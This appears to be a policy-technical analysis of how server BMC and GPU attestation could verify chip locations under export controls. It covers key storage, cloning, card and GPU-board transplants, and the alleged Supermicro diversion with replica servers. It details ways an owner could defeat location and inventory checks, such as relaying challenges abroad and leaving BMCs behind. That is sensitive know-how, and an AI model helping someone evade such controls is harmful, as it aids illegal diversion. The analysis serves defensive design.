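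Firmware altered as in the Supermicro case would lose the old signing key, provided the measurement covers the part that changed. But an intruder who takes over genuine firmware while it runs can copy the key from memory. When the maker fixes the flaw, the update changes the firmware's fingerprint and therefore the key. The intruder can't compute the new key without the secret from an earlier stage, and the copied key stops working if the registry stops accepting the old firmware.

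The device still needs a lasting identity that links its old key to its new one. A key derived from the device secret at the earliest stage can provide this identity by signing a certificate for each later key. That early key most needs protection, because anyone who copied it could certify a signing key of their choice.

The table compares the six places, assuming an intruder has full control of the BMC's software, which is more than an ordinary administrator account gives.

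| Where the key is | Can the intruder read it, or only have it sign? | Does it survive a firmware change? | Can the maker replace or revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in flash | Read it | Usually, if the update leaves the settings area alone; a full rewrite can erase it | Replace with a new file; revoke the certificate |
| Encrypted flash, unlocked by a key in the main chip | Read it, once the BMC has decrypted it | Yes, if the new firmware can still unlock it | Replace the file, but not the unlocking key in the chip |
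| OTP memory, as in the AST2600 | Read it, if BMC software does the signing; otherwise depends on the chip's protections | Yes | Replace only if there is spare room; revoke the certificate |
| TPM on the BMC's bus | Only have it sign | Yes, unless its use depends on measurements | Create a new key in the same TPM; revoke the old certificate |
| ERoT or other root-of-trust chip | Only have it sign | Yes, for changes to the BMC's firmware | Revoke the certificate; a new factory identity normally means a new chip |
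| Derived at each start | Read the key given to the running firmware, but not the device secret | The identity does; the signing key changes | An update replaces the signing key; the device secret is permanent |

The entries for the TPM, the ERoT and the device secret describe what these designs do when they work as intended.

### Does a dedicated chip end the problem?

A dedicated chip runs much less code than a BMC, which usually has a full operating system, a web server and remote-console software. But the chip's firmware still has flaws. MacDonald and colleagues tested how many flaws an automated search could find in three open-source projects: Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers build into data-centre processors; OpenTitan, a separate security chip; and OpenPRoT, firmware for chips that check a server's other components.

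The tool, MJOLNIR, uses several language-model agents. Some read the source code file by file and report possible flaws, and a reviewer agent tries to reject each one. Another agent then writes a test to reproduce the remaining flaws in the project's own simulator or test suite. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security.

| Code examined | Findings the maintainers judged | Confirmed |
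|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, main firmware (nine runs, three models) | 39 | 37 |
| Caliptra, companion control unit | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra, module that derives identities for other components | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan, early start-up firmware | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan, hardware design | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT, services | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 64 |

The study found fewer than 64 different flaws, because nine runs searched the same Caliptra firmware and the total counts a flaw each time a run found it. One model's three runs produced 24 of the 37 Caliptra findings, and the study's approximate matching grouped those 24 into 16 separate issues.

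A finding counted if the code left out a protection that the project requires, even if nobody had shown an attack on a real device. More than one maintainer judged 56 of the findings, and they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance, mainly because one reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. The researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the source code. For these reasons, the total can't be compared with the 123 confirmed flaws in Moore's survey of BMC firmware.

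The study also listed 34 security flaws that Caliptra's developers fixed between April and October 2026. Five had published CVE numbers, the most serious being CVE-2026-5818, an authentication bypass in firmware updates for the companion control unit. In another of the 34, the chip's permanent start-up code did not lock its long-lived identity root keys against being overwritten. The study does not report that anyone could read the keys.

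Caliptra's developers can correct its permanent code only in new chips, whereas a BMC maker can send out new firmware for owners to install. Moving the key to a dedicated chip therefore makes flaws rarer, but some of them cannot be patched.

The study did not include NVIDIA's ERoTs, so it can't show how many flaws those chips have, but its results make it unreasonable to assume there are none. MJOLNIR works from source code, and a run on Caliptra's main firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model. A maker can therefore run such searches cheaply before it fixes a design in silicon.

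A dedicated chip still makes the key much harder to copy. An intruder who can run code on the BMC would also need either a second flaw, in the chip itself, which is a smaller target, or a physical attack on the chip. All three projects require defences against physical attacks. That is the right standard for export controls, because the chip sits in the owner's building, where the owner has unlimited time to attack it.

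### Misusing a key that stays where it is

An intruder in the BMC doesn't need a copy of the key if the chip will sign false statements on request. A chip with a general-purpose signing key signs whatever data the BMC supplies, including an outdated list of GPUs, while an ERoT uses its key to sign only its own measurements. TPMs support both kinds of key, because their standard lets a key's creator restrict it to signing statements that the TPM itself has produced. A registry that accepts a TPM key should therefore check whether the key is restricted in this way, as well as whether it can leave the chip.

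An owner who misuses the key in place, without copying it, needs the chip to be powered and reachable for every answer, and each answer has to travel from wherever the chip is. If the BMC went abroad with the server, a delay check could no longer place it at the approved site. Misuse in place is therefore enough to lie about what is in a server, but to lie about where the server is, the owner has to copy the key or leave the part that holds it behind.

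### How a verifier might notice a clone

A signature from a clone with a copied key is mathematically the same as one from the original, so an inspector can't detect the clone by examining a single answer. Timing the answer doesn't help if the inspector challenges the clone directly, because the clone can sign the challenge itself without relaying it to the original.

The registry can look for signs that two devices are using one identity. The clearest would be two answers at the same moment from places too far apart for one device. Suppose two landmarks are a distance *D* apart and challenge the same identity at the same time. The delay formula gives each a limit, *d₁* and *d₂*, on how far away the answering device can be. If

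*d₁ + d₂ < D*

no single place lies within both limits, so two devices must have answered. Singapore and Frankfurt are about 10,000 km apart. If each landmark finds that the device is within 1,000 km, there are two of them. Slower answers weaken the test. If each answer shows 50 milliseconds of travel, the limits grow to 5,000 km each, and one device halfway between could in principle have sent both.

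When the answers come at different times, the registry can check whether the server could have made the journey. In the same example, the device must have moved at least 8,000 km. If only three hours passed, it would have needed to travel at about 2,700 km/h, three times the speed of an airliner. At 900 km/h the journey takes nearly nine hours, so the test works only if the registry receives both answers within that time. One challenge a day is too infrequent, because an aircraft could cover 21,600 km in 24 hours, farther than any two places on Earth are apart. A more practical rule allows for the time it takes to unplug, pack, ship and install a server, or treats any unannounced move as a reason to investigate.

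A signed counter can reveal a copied key regardless of distance. The device adds one to the counter each time it signs and includes the number in the signed message. Suppose someone copies the key when the counter is at 500. The clone answers the next challenge with 501, and the original also sends 501 when it answers a later one. The repeated number indicates to the registry that something is wrong. The TPM standard already includes a clock reading and a restart count in signed reports, and these could serve a similar purpose.

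All three tests miss the clone if the original is switched off or kept from contacting the registry, because each test looks for a conflict between two devices. The clone answers from the expected place, never has to travel, and continues the counter from 501 without a gap. This is the most likely case under export controls, since a company that has sent its server abroad has a strong reason to keep it from contacting the registry. The tests are better at catching an outsider who copied an honest operator's key, because the operator's own BMC keeps answering.

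A dishonest owner could later bring the original back into service, for instance before an inspection. Its counter would be behind the clone's, but the owner could request signatures from it until it caught up, so the counter would reveal the swap only if the owner neglected to do this.

Another test examines the clone alone, by timing its signatures. A small modern computer may sign faster than the BMC's security chip can, and a registry that knew the chip's normal speed might notice. The owner can defeat this test by adding a short delay before each answer. Evidence that the clone can't produce, such as a signature from hardware it doesn't have, would help more.

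### Withdrawing a copied key

Once a registry suspects a copy, it can stop accepting the certificate immediately, wherever the key was stored. But it can't tell from the signatures which device is the original, so it has to cut off both. Someone who had copied an honest operator's key could deliberately answer a challenge from the wrong country and get the operator's server cut off. A registry would need an inspection or some other independent check before it treated a conflict as proof of smuggling.

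The operator then needs a new key, and the maker or registry must confirm that it is giving the key to the right machine. If the copied key was the BMC's only proof of identity, the thief can request the replacement as convincingly as the owner can. A technician could install the new key in person, at some cost. A separate factory key in a TPM, or an early key derived from the device secret, could certify the replacement remotely, unless the thief got that key too.

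Revoking a key is much more disruptive when boards share it. If a registry had relied on the keys in Supermicro's 2013 firmware, revoking one would have cut off every board that used it. The owners could not have replaced the SSH key until Supermicro provided new firmware.

The iLO 5 has a related problem. Gazet and colleagues concluded that its secure boot was permanently broken because HPE had no way to revoke old software components in the hardware. They showed this by booting the BMC with a vulnerable early kernel and newer firmware.

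## Moving the BMC away from the GPUs

A security chip that never releases its key prevents cloning, but an owner can still falsify a server's location by moving the GPUs and leaving the chip behind. In an eight-GPU server, the host BMC and the GPUs sit on separate assemblies. In many recent servers, the BMC is on its own card, which a technician can replace by undoing a few screws.

### The management card

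Server makers used to put the BMC on the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), an Open Compute Project standard, moves it to a plug-in card that fits any motherboard with a matching slot.

Nguyen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0*, publish a complete design for such a card, which Lenovo developed with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The card carries:

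- the BMC, an ASPEED AST2600
- a root-of-trust chip, the AST1060, which checks the firmware of both the BMC and the host before either starts
- flash memory that holds the firmware of both
- a removable TPM, held in place by a tamper-proof screw

The host uses this TPM, which is on the same card as the BMC. A registry might ask for a second signature from the host's TPM to back up the BMC's. On a server with this kind of card, the second signature would add little, because separating the card from the GPUs separates both keys from them.

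Server makers wanted the card because it lets them design the motherboard and the management hardware separately. According to Antmicro, an engineering company that publishes an open design for a DC-SCM card, BMCs used to need custom software for every new server model, which slowed development and tied customers to one supplier. With a common slot, one card can work with several motherboards and server generations. A technician can also replace a failed BMC without replacing the motherboard.

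*The OCP DC-SCM HFF is Taking Over*, an article on the server review site ServeTheHome, gives two commercial reasons for putting the BMC on a separate card. Dell can sell the same server with either its own iDRAC or an ASPEED controller, depending on the customer. Makers can also sell one design worldwide with regional variations, and they commonly use different BMCs and encryption for China. Someone who receives a diverted server without its card may therefore be able to buy a compatible replacement.

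ServeTheHome describes the card as "just about everywhere" and shows it in servers from Dell, Supermicro, ASUS and Gigabyte, though some server shapes have no room for it. This is a reviewer's impression, not a market count. Other companies sell cards too, including the contract manufacturer Flex (2025), which offers two models and will adapt them to a customer's requirements. A registry that identified servers by their cards might therefore have to deal with card makers as well as server makers.

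### What ties a card to its motherboard

The Argus card locks from inside the server's case, so nobody can pull it out from the back without opening the case. The standard also allows for a switch that records when someone opens the cover, with a small battery to keep it working while the server is unplugged. These measures protect the owner from visitors and accidents, but they do little against an owner who can open the case at any time and say the recorded openings were for maintenance.

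When the card starts, its BMC also checks the motherboard by reading an identification record from it. The design lets the BMC authenticate the board cryptographically too, but doesn't require it. If the BMC doesn't recognise the board, the host does not start, but the BMC still runs in a reduced mode in which an administrator can use the remote console and install BMC firmware through Redfish. The list of functions in this mode does not mention attestation, so whether the BMC would still answer a registry depends on the maker's firmware.

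A card can also run without a server. Flex supplies an adapter board that lets developers test the BMC's software and the card's hardware this way. A response from a BMC therefore isn't evidence that a motherboard is attached, let alone GPUs.

### Replacing the card in an eight-GPU server

Lenovo's SR680a V3 holds eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR680a V3 Hardware Maintenance Guide* (2025) has separate replacement procedures for the motherboard, the GPU board, individual GPUs, the HMC and the system I/O board. Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement* gives DC-SCM as another name for the system I/O board, and in the SR680a V3 the board's cable runs to a motherboard connector marked DC-SCM. The guide gives the firmware and the root-of-trust module as reasons the server needs this board. The BMC is presumably on it too, given the DC-SCM standard.

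Lenovo's *Install the system I/O board* describes how to replace the card in another version of the same server. The technician removes the shelf that holds the processors, connects the new card's cable, slides the card into place and tightens four screws. Afterwards, they update the BMC and host firmware, restore the server's saved configuration and reinstall the licence for any paid BMC features. Turning on the host's secure boot is optional.

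Lenovo allows only technicians it has certified to replace the card, but the published steps show no sign of a lock that enforces this rule. The steps also do not include transferring a key from the old card, so if the identity key is on the card, the repaired server will identify itself to the registry as a different device.

### Who enters the serial number

A registry may be unable to rely on the serial number that a repaired server's BMC reports, because on many servers a technician enters that number. After a motherboard replacement, Lenovo's *Update the machine type and serial number* requires the technician to enter both fields, and Lenovo's configuration tool stores them in the BMC. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* also lists two optional fields, the owner's asset tag and the UUID, a long number that software uses to tell machines apart.

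On one server that holds several computers in a tray, the technician derives each computer's serial number from the label on the front of the tray. Because the electronic record comes from that label, a registry gains no independent check by comparing the two.

On another Lenovo model, the start-up menu tool can set the machine type and serial number only while both are empty. It can therefore give a new board any serial number but can't overwrite an existing one. Lenovo also offers a command-line tool for the same fields, but states this restriction only for the menu tool.

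The published steps for the SR680a V3's card don't mention the serial number. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR665 V3 User Guide*, for a server without an HGX board, calls for re-entering the number when the technician replaces the processor board together with the firmware and root-of-trust module. This suggests that the number survives when only the module is replaced, at least on that server. The rules therefore vary by model, and a registry's operators would need to know them for each one.

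On any model, a serial number that people can type in can't prove which machine is responding. A certificate for an identity key is stronger evidence, but only about the part that holds the key.

### The boundary between the host and the GPUs

The owner can separate the host BMC from the GPUs by removing either the management card or the HGX board, which is a separate assembly that holds the GPUs. A lock on the card or a check of the motherboard makes no difference if the owner removes the HGX board, because the host BMC stays in its slot.

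An identity key in the HMC would attest only to the HMC's identity, not to that of the eight GPUs around it. The HMC seems better suited than the host BMC to identifying the GPUs because it stays with the GPU board when the board is moved. In the SR680a V3, though, the HMC is also on a removable card, and technicians can replace the GPUs one at a time.

The SR680a V3 can also run without GPUs. For troubleshooting, Lenovo's guide lists the minimum parts needed to start the server, which include the motherboard, two processors, 16 memory modules, the system I/O board, power supplies and fans, but no GPUs. With the GPUs removed, the BMC would still answer and the host would still start normally.

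NVIDIA's DGX H100 has the same boundary, between its two trays. It is unclear whether its host BMC is on a removable card, but the owner doesn't need to remove the BMC if they can take out the whole GPU tray.

The GB200 rack has a different layout, with four GPUs and the BMC in each compute tray. NVIDIA mounts each CPU on the same module as two GPUs, so the GPUs can't be moved without the CPUs. If the owner ships a whole tray, the BMC goes with it, and a delay check could then show that the tray had moved. To defeat the check, the owner would have to remove the BMC from the tray. It is also unclear whether the BMC has its own card in these trays, and this may depend on which company built them.

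| System | GPUs per host BMC | How the GPUs could leave without the BMC | Is the host BMC on a removable card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo SR680a V3 | 8 | Remove the GPU board, or move the card to another machine | Yes, by inference from the standard |
| DGX H100 | 8 | Remove the GPU tray | Unclear |
| GB200 compute tray | 4 | Take the BMC, or the modules with the CPUs and GPUs, out of the tray | Unclear |

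If a registry identified the whole rack by its nine switch trays, whose attestation is the best documented, the owner could remove all 72 GPUs and leave those trays running.

### A thousand servers without GPUs

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 eight-GPU servers at an approved data centre and identifies each one only by the key in its host BMC. The owner ships all 8,000 GPUs abroad on their HGX boards and leaves the rest of each server plugged in.

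All 1,000 location checks still pass, because no BMC has moved. A registry that counted eight GPUs for each passed check would record 8,000 GPUs at the site when there were none. It would also record 8,000 if the owner had shipped only 800 or 4,000 of them.

The effect of a passed check on the registry's confidence can be written as

*odds after = odds before × P(pass if the GPUs are there) ÷ P(pass if they are gone)*

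where the odds are those that the GPUs are on site, and *P* means probability. If the owner leaves the BMCs behind, the two probabilities are equal, even allowing for a few BMCs that are offline on any given day. Their ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The check has some value against an owner who ships complete servers, because their BMCs would go silent or answer too slowly.

The transplant might leave a trace, because Lenovo's safety checklist requires technicians to disconnect the power, which also turns off the BMC. Suppose each server is unplugged for two hours and the registry challenges each BMC once a day at a random time. Each server would then have a 2 in 24 chance of missing a challenge, so the registry would expect about 83 missed answers from 1,000 servers. The registry would probably investigate if they all came in one week, but over a year they would look like routine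 maintenance. Hourly challenges would reveal every two-hour outage, but not what happened during it.

An inspector who walked past the racks would see 1,000 genuine servers with genuine labels, connected management ports and working status lights. The BMC's web page would open, and the host could start its operating system. It would take a closer look to discover the truth:

- With the case open, the space for the GPU board is empty.
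- The host's operating system finds no GPUs. This is better evidence than the BMC's list of parts, which altered BMC firmware could falsify, but the owner also controls the host's software.
- The site uses far too little electricity. Each B200 has a rated power of 1,000 watts, so 8,000 of them could draw 8 megawatts. The Argus card draws at most about 20 watts, so 1,000 such cards would need no more than 20 kilowatts, a quarter of one per cent of that. The rest of the idle servers would add to this, but not enough to close the gap.

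Running a known calculation on the GPUs of a randomly chosen server would expose the scheme at the first attempt if all the GPUs had gone. If the owner had stripped only a fraction *p* of the servers, the chance of finding at least one among *n* random picks would be approximately

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a tenth of the servers were stripped, checking 20 would find at least one of them about 88% of the time, and checking 30 about 96%. These figures hold only if the inspector, rather than the operator, chooses the servers from the whole registered list.

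### The dummy servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers with restricted NVIDIA chips to China. The indictment describes a simpler way of misleading inspectors. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

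The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use. According to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, prosecutors put its purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion and allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and that thousands of non-working replicas took their place at the buyer's sites.

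The replicas were allegedly staged for both Supermicro's own compliance staff and the US government. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that an auditor who should have been checking a warehouse was enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (Nonpro Archive, 2026) describes preparations for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

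Only part of this has gone beyond allegation. Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on 1 April, and Tom's Hardware reported that the judge set a trial for 2 November. Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October in a deal with prosecutors. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that he admitted helping to divert the servers and will be sentenced in September 2027. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026), which cites Datacenter Dynamics, lists his four counts as conspiracy to evade export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice.

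Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt on those counts. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang had not appeared in court by October. The plea also does not confirm every detail of the indictment, so the account of the hair dryer remains the prosecutors' version. They have released surveillance stills that they say show Sun and a broker preparing the replicas. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court, which suggests there was no verdict on Liaw by then. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which the company disputes.

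The alleged scheme did not need to involve the BMCs because the inspectors relied on labels. A replica with no working electronics can't sign a challenge, so an auditor could have exposed the replicas remotely by asking each server for a signed response. A key held in each BMC would have been an improvement on a label here, because the smugglers would have had to keep a genuine, powered BMC at the site for each server, and the buyers in China would have needed replacements.

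That is more work than moving stickers, but people who could produce thousands of replicas, as the indictment alleges, could do it. A replica with a genuine management card inside would answer the challenge and carry the right label. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. The replica's BMC would work normally, so an inspector would have to test the GPUs to expose the fake.

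### Repairs that look like smuggling

Honest operators also replace cards and GPU boards, and in a registry that relies on host BMC keys, these repairs produce the same signals as a transplant.

| What happened | What the registry receives | Where the registered GPUs are |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a faulty GPU board | A short outage, then normal answers from the same key | Returned to the maker, with new GPUs at the site |
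| The owner ships the GPU board abroad | A short outage, then normal answers from the same key | Abroad |
| A technician replaces a faulty management card | The old key goes silent, and an unknown key may appear with the old serial number | At the site |
| The owner ships the server abroad with its card and sets up another machine under its serial number | The old key goes silent, and an unknown key appears with the old serial number | Abroad |

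The registry cannot distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. It could respond to every such event, respond to none, or ask for paperwork.

Responding to every event would mean many false alarms. Suppose a registry covers 100,000 servers and 2% of them, or 2,000, need a new management card or GPU board each year. If smugglers also moved the GPUs out of 100 servers that year, only one in 21 of the 2,100 events would be a diversion. Inspecting each one would take more than eight visits every working day. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections too costly for routine use and describe BIS, the agency that would have to organise them, as short of money and working with outdated technology. The estimate also assumes that the registry detects every repair, but with daily challenges it would miss most of the short outages in the first two rows.

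If the registry ignored repairs, an owner could describe any transplant as a repair. The registry could require the maker to confirm each repair, since the maker supplies the spare parts and, in Lenovo's case, certifies the technicians. The maker's record could link the new card's certificate to the old server and list the GPUs on any new board. Dell's factory-signed parts list would also need updating, or a legitimate replacement would appear as a mismatch.

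The registry would then depend on the maker's service records and the people who write them. Two of the three defendants in the Supermicro case worked for the maker, although the charges against them are unproven. Alternatively, the GPUs could supply evidence that is signed together with the BMC's answer. The registry could then distinguish a replacement BMC card in a server with the same eight GPUs from an original card that has been separated from them. Even then, someone would have to update the list of GPUs after every replacement, and the registry would have to decide whose report of the change to accept.

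## Tying the BMC's answer to the GPUs

In the example with the 1,000 stripped servers, every location check passed because the registry received answers only from the BMCs. To check the GPUs, a registry needs evidence that involves them, and there are four main ways to get it. The BMC can sign a list of the GPUs it finds, the factory can sign a list of the server's parts, each GPU can sign for itself, or the BMC and the GPUs can authenticate each other and sign together.

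*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) cites earlier work that distinguishes existence checking, which shows that a genuine component exists somewhere, from residence checking, which shows that it is in a particular machine. A June 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes current attestation and location mechanisms as addressing their concerns "in isolation and incompletely".

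### A list that the BMC signs

The simplest design uses information the BMC already collects. The registry sends a random number. The host BMC reads each GPU's serial number through the HMC, adds the random number and signs the result with its identity key. The registry then compares the serial numbers with its records.

The Open Compute Project specification *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer et al., 2023) also begins by finding out which devices are present, but it then requires the verifier to check a certificate and a signature from each one. A BMC that only reads serial numbers does neither check.

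If the BMC is honest, a missing GPU's serial number will be absent from its answer to the next challenge. A switched-off server can look the same, because some BMCs, such as Dell's, don't list the GPU board while the server is off. The registry would therefore have to require servers to be on for some challenges.

A compromised BMC can sign last month's list together with today's random number. An uncompromised host BMC can also sign a false list if an intruder controls the HMC that supplies the list. Serial numbers aren't secret, so any device that returned the right eight numbers in place of the GPU board would also lead the host BMC to sign a false list.

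Suppose the owner of the 1,000 servers again ships all 8,000 GPUs abroad. With honest BMCs, the registry receives 1,000 lists without a single GPU and learns of the removal at once. With compromised BMCs, it receives 1,000 complete lists and records 8,000 GPUs at a site that has none. The value of a complete list depends on *c*, the probability that an owner who removed the GPUs also took control of the BMCs. If honest servers always pass, the earlier formula becomes

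*odds after = odds before ÷ c*

If *c* is 10%, a complete list multiplies the odds that the GPUs are on site by ten. If *c* is 90%, it multiplies them by only 1.1. One working attack is enough for an owner with 1,000 identical servers, and someone prepared to smuggle 8,000 GPUs would probably make the effort to develop it. So *c* is likely to be high for smuggling on that scale, which is the case that matters most.

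In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022), Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues place accelerators that can't attest behind a trusted security controller, which attests on their behalf. They point out that someone with physical access could bypass the controller by connecting the accelerators directly to each other. Their design therefore assumes that the controller, unlike a host BMC, sits in a container that detects and prevents tampering.

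### A list signed at the factory

The *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. It defines a platform certificate, which states that a specific machine contains particular roots of trust and a specific set of components. The certificate can also give each component's maker, model and serial number. The format is well established, since the group published version 1.1 in April 2020.

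Dell's Secured Component Verification, which NCC Group reviewed, works similarly. Dell signs the list with a key in a hardware security module, a device built to protect signing keys, and stores the certificate both centrally and in the server's iDRAC. A registry could therefore get the list from Dell without asking the server's owner.

The certificate proves that certain parts were together on the day of assembly. Checking whether they are still together requires comparing the certificate with the current inventory. An uncompromised BMC reports that inventory and, in Dell's design, proves that it holds the key named in the certificate. A compromised BMC can't change the factory's list, but it has the list in its own storage and can report the same parts. The inventory would then match even if a GPU were missing, so the 1,000 stripped servers would pass, just as they do with lists from compromised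 BMCs.

A factory list is more useful for telling the registry which GPUs belong to which server. A registry that collects signatures from GPUs needs to know this before the first challenge. The list would have to identify every GPU on the HGX board by its certificate, since a serial number alone would not let the registry check a signature. The TCG format has room for this because it lets makers add information about each component.

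NVIDIA builds the HGX board and another company puts it into a server, so no single factory has a record of the server's whole history. The Trusted Computing Group defines delta certificates, in which system integrators and resellers record changes made after the machine left the factory. Repairs need these certificates too, because a server with a replaced GPU no longer matches its factory list. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where operators replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs each year. At that rate, a fleet of 8,000 GPUs would need 36 replacements a year, and about one eight-GPU server in 28 would stop matching its factory list within a year. Someone the registry trusts would have to sign each change, but resellers are among the companies a smuggler might use.

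### A signature from every GPU

Andersen and Edery describe a design in which operators trust the BMC only to deliver messages, as an "availability-only actor". The registry sends a random number to the BMC, which forwards it to all eight GPUs. Each GPU signs the number and its firmware measurements with its own key. The BMC returns the signatures, and the registry checks each GPU's certificate against its record for that server.

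The BMC must be able to reach every GPU's root of trust without help from the host. On Hopper boards, the root of trust it reaches may be the ERoT, whose signature is only indirect evidence of the GPU.

An uncompromised BMC can relay the GPUs' signatures whatever operating system the host runs. A compromised BMC can block or delay the signatures but can't forge them, so a missing GPU means a missing signature, and the registry can identify which one. If the owner of the 1,000 servers ships away all 8,000 GPUs and does nothing else, no signatures arrive, whether or not the BMCs are compromised. If the owner ships away 800, exactly 800 signatures are missing.

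Some GPUs will also go silent because they fail. At the replacement rate above, a fleet of this size would lose about three a month. Failures could not explain 800 silent GPUs, but an owner who removed two or three a month might pass them off as failures unless the registry asked to see the broken parts.

The BMC could add its own signature to the eight from the GPUs, but a registry shouldn't conclude from nine valid signatures that all nine devices are in one machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a similar mistake in attesting protected CPUs. An attacker presents a genuine report from one machine with a genuine certificate chain from an organisation that runs other machines, and the verifier doesn't notice that they have different origins.

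### When the registered GPU answers from abroad

GPUs that have left the country can still sign the registry's random number. The owner only has to forward it to them over the network and send back their signatures. The owner doesn't need to control the BMC to do this, because the owner runs the network between the BMC and the registry.

Researchers know this as a cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) credits Parno with identifying the problem that a verifier can tell it is communicating with a genuine TPM, but not whether that TPM is the intended one. A registry that records each GPU's certificate prevents the simplest version of the attack, because a substitute GPU would have the wrong certificate. The record doesn't help when the registered GPU itself signs from the wrong country, because every signature is valid and only the delay can expose the relay.

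In principle, timing works well here because the landmark times the whole exchange, so the distance limit applies to the GPU that signed, no matter how many BMCs and networks the message passed through. In an IAPS example with a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo, the measured one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km of the landmark. For a chip in Shanghai, the measured time is 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km, so a regulator could not rule out China.

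Those times come from ordinary internet routes and leave out the time the chip needs to compute its answer. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so a signal on a direct fibre could make the round trip in 14 milliseconds, compared with 9.3 for a chip actually in Tokyo. If the owner had such a fibre, the landmark would have to distinguish the two locations by a difference of less than 5 milliseconds.

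Attestation takes much longer than that. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for confidential AI computing, reports that 100 attestations of a protected virtual machine with an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. This excludes network delay, because the verifier ran on the same computer as the machine being checked. The time covers the CPU's evidence and the verifier's checks as well as the GPU's signature, so the GPU's share must be smaller, but the experiment didn't measure it separately.

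The landmark can subtract only the part of the signing time that nobody could shorten, and the rest loosens the distance limit.

| Signing time the landmark can't safely subtract | Distance added to the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km |
| 31 milliseconds (one standard deviation in *EnclaveX*) | 3,100 km |
| 63 milliseconds (two standard deviations) | 6,300 km |
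| 1,161 milliseconds (the whole average) | 116,000 km |

A timing uncertainty of 31 milliseconds raises the distance limit for the Tokyo chip from 933 km to about 4,000 km, a range that includes Shanghai and Beijing.

The landmark can reduce random variation by repeating the challenge and keeping the fastest answer. At 1.16 seconds each, 100 attempts take about two minutes. Repetition doesn't help if the owner can make the attestation faster than the registry assumes, and part of the 1.16 seconds is spent running software on the owner's own computers. Speeding up the attestation by only 1.7% would hide the 20-millisecond round trip between Singapore and the Chinese mainland.

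The result for the 1,000 servers therefore depends on how much uncertainty about signing time the registry must tolerate. The table assumes that the data centre and a landmark are in Singapore, and that the owner has shipped all 8,000 GPUs to the mainland.

| What the owner does after shipping the GPUs | GPUs recorded from BMC-signed lists | GPUs recorded from GPU signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
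| Alters the BMC firmware | 8,000 | 0 |
| Alters the firmware and relays challenges; the registry tolerates 5 milliseconds of doubt | 8,000 | 0 |
| Alters the firmware and relays challenges; the registry tolerates 30 milliseconds of doubt | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The owner has to work harder in the last row than in the second, because all 8,000 GPUs must stay reachable over a fast connection to Singapore and whoever bought them must let them answer.

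A shorter exchange would remove most of the doubt. The GPU and the registry could agree on a secret before the timing starts, so that the GPU only has to combine the random number with the secret during the timed step, which is much faster than a full attestation. The GPU's firmware would have to keep the secret from the owner, who could otherwise have a small computer in Singapore answer instead. This would need new firmware, but Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype of delay-based checking on the H100, so the chip can at least take part in a timed exchange.

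### Pairing the BMC with the GPUs

In the last of the four designs, which is meant to prove residence, the factory stores each GPU's public key in the BMC and the BMC's public key in each GPU. When a challenge arrives, the BMC and the GPUs authenticate each other and then sign the same random number.

*SGXIO* (2017) proposes a one-sided version for a TPM and a sealed program on the CPU. The program receives the TPM's public key during system assembly and then rejects answers from any other TPM.

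*PRA-TLS* (2026) goes further by checking that two sealed programs are on the same machine. Each program derives a secret key from the hardware it runs on. One encrypts the verifier's random number with its key, and the other has to decrypt it. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

That method works because both programs get their key from the same hardware. A BMC and a GPU are separate chips, so the factory would have to install a shared secret in each, and the secret would remain in both if the owner separated them. An owner could then replace the short connection inside the server with a long one to another country. The BMC and the GPU would still authenticate each other, and both signatures would be valid. Pairing prevents the owner from combining evidence from unrelated machines, but it does not prevent a transplant, because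 the owner has the original parts.

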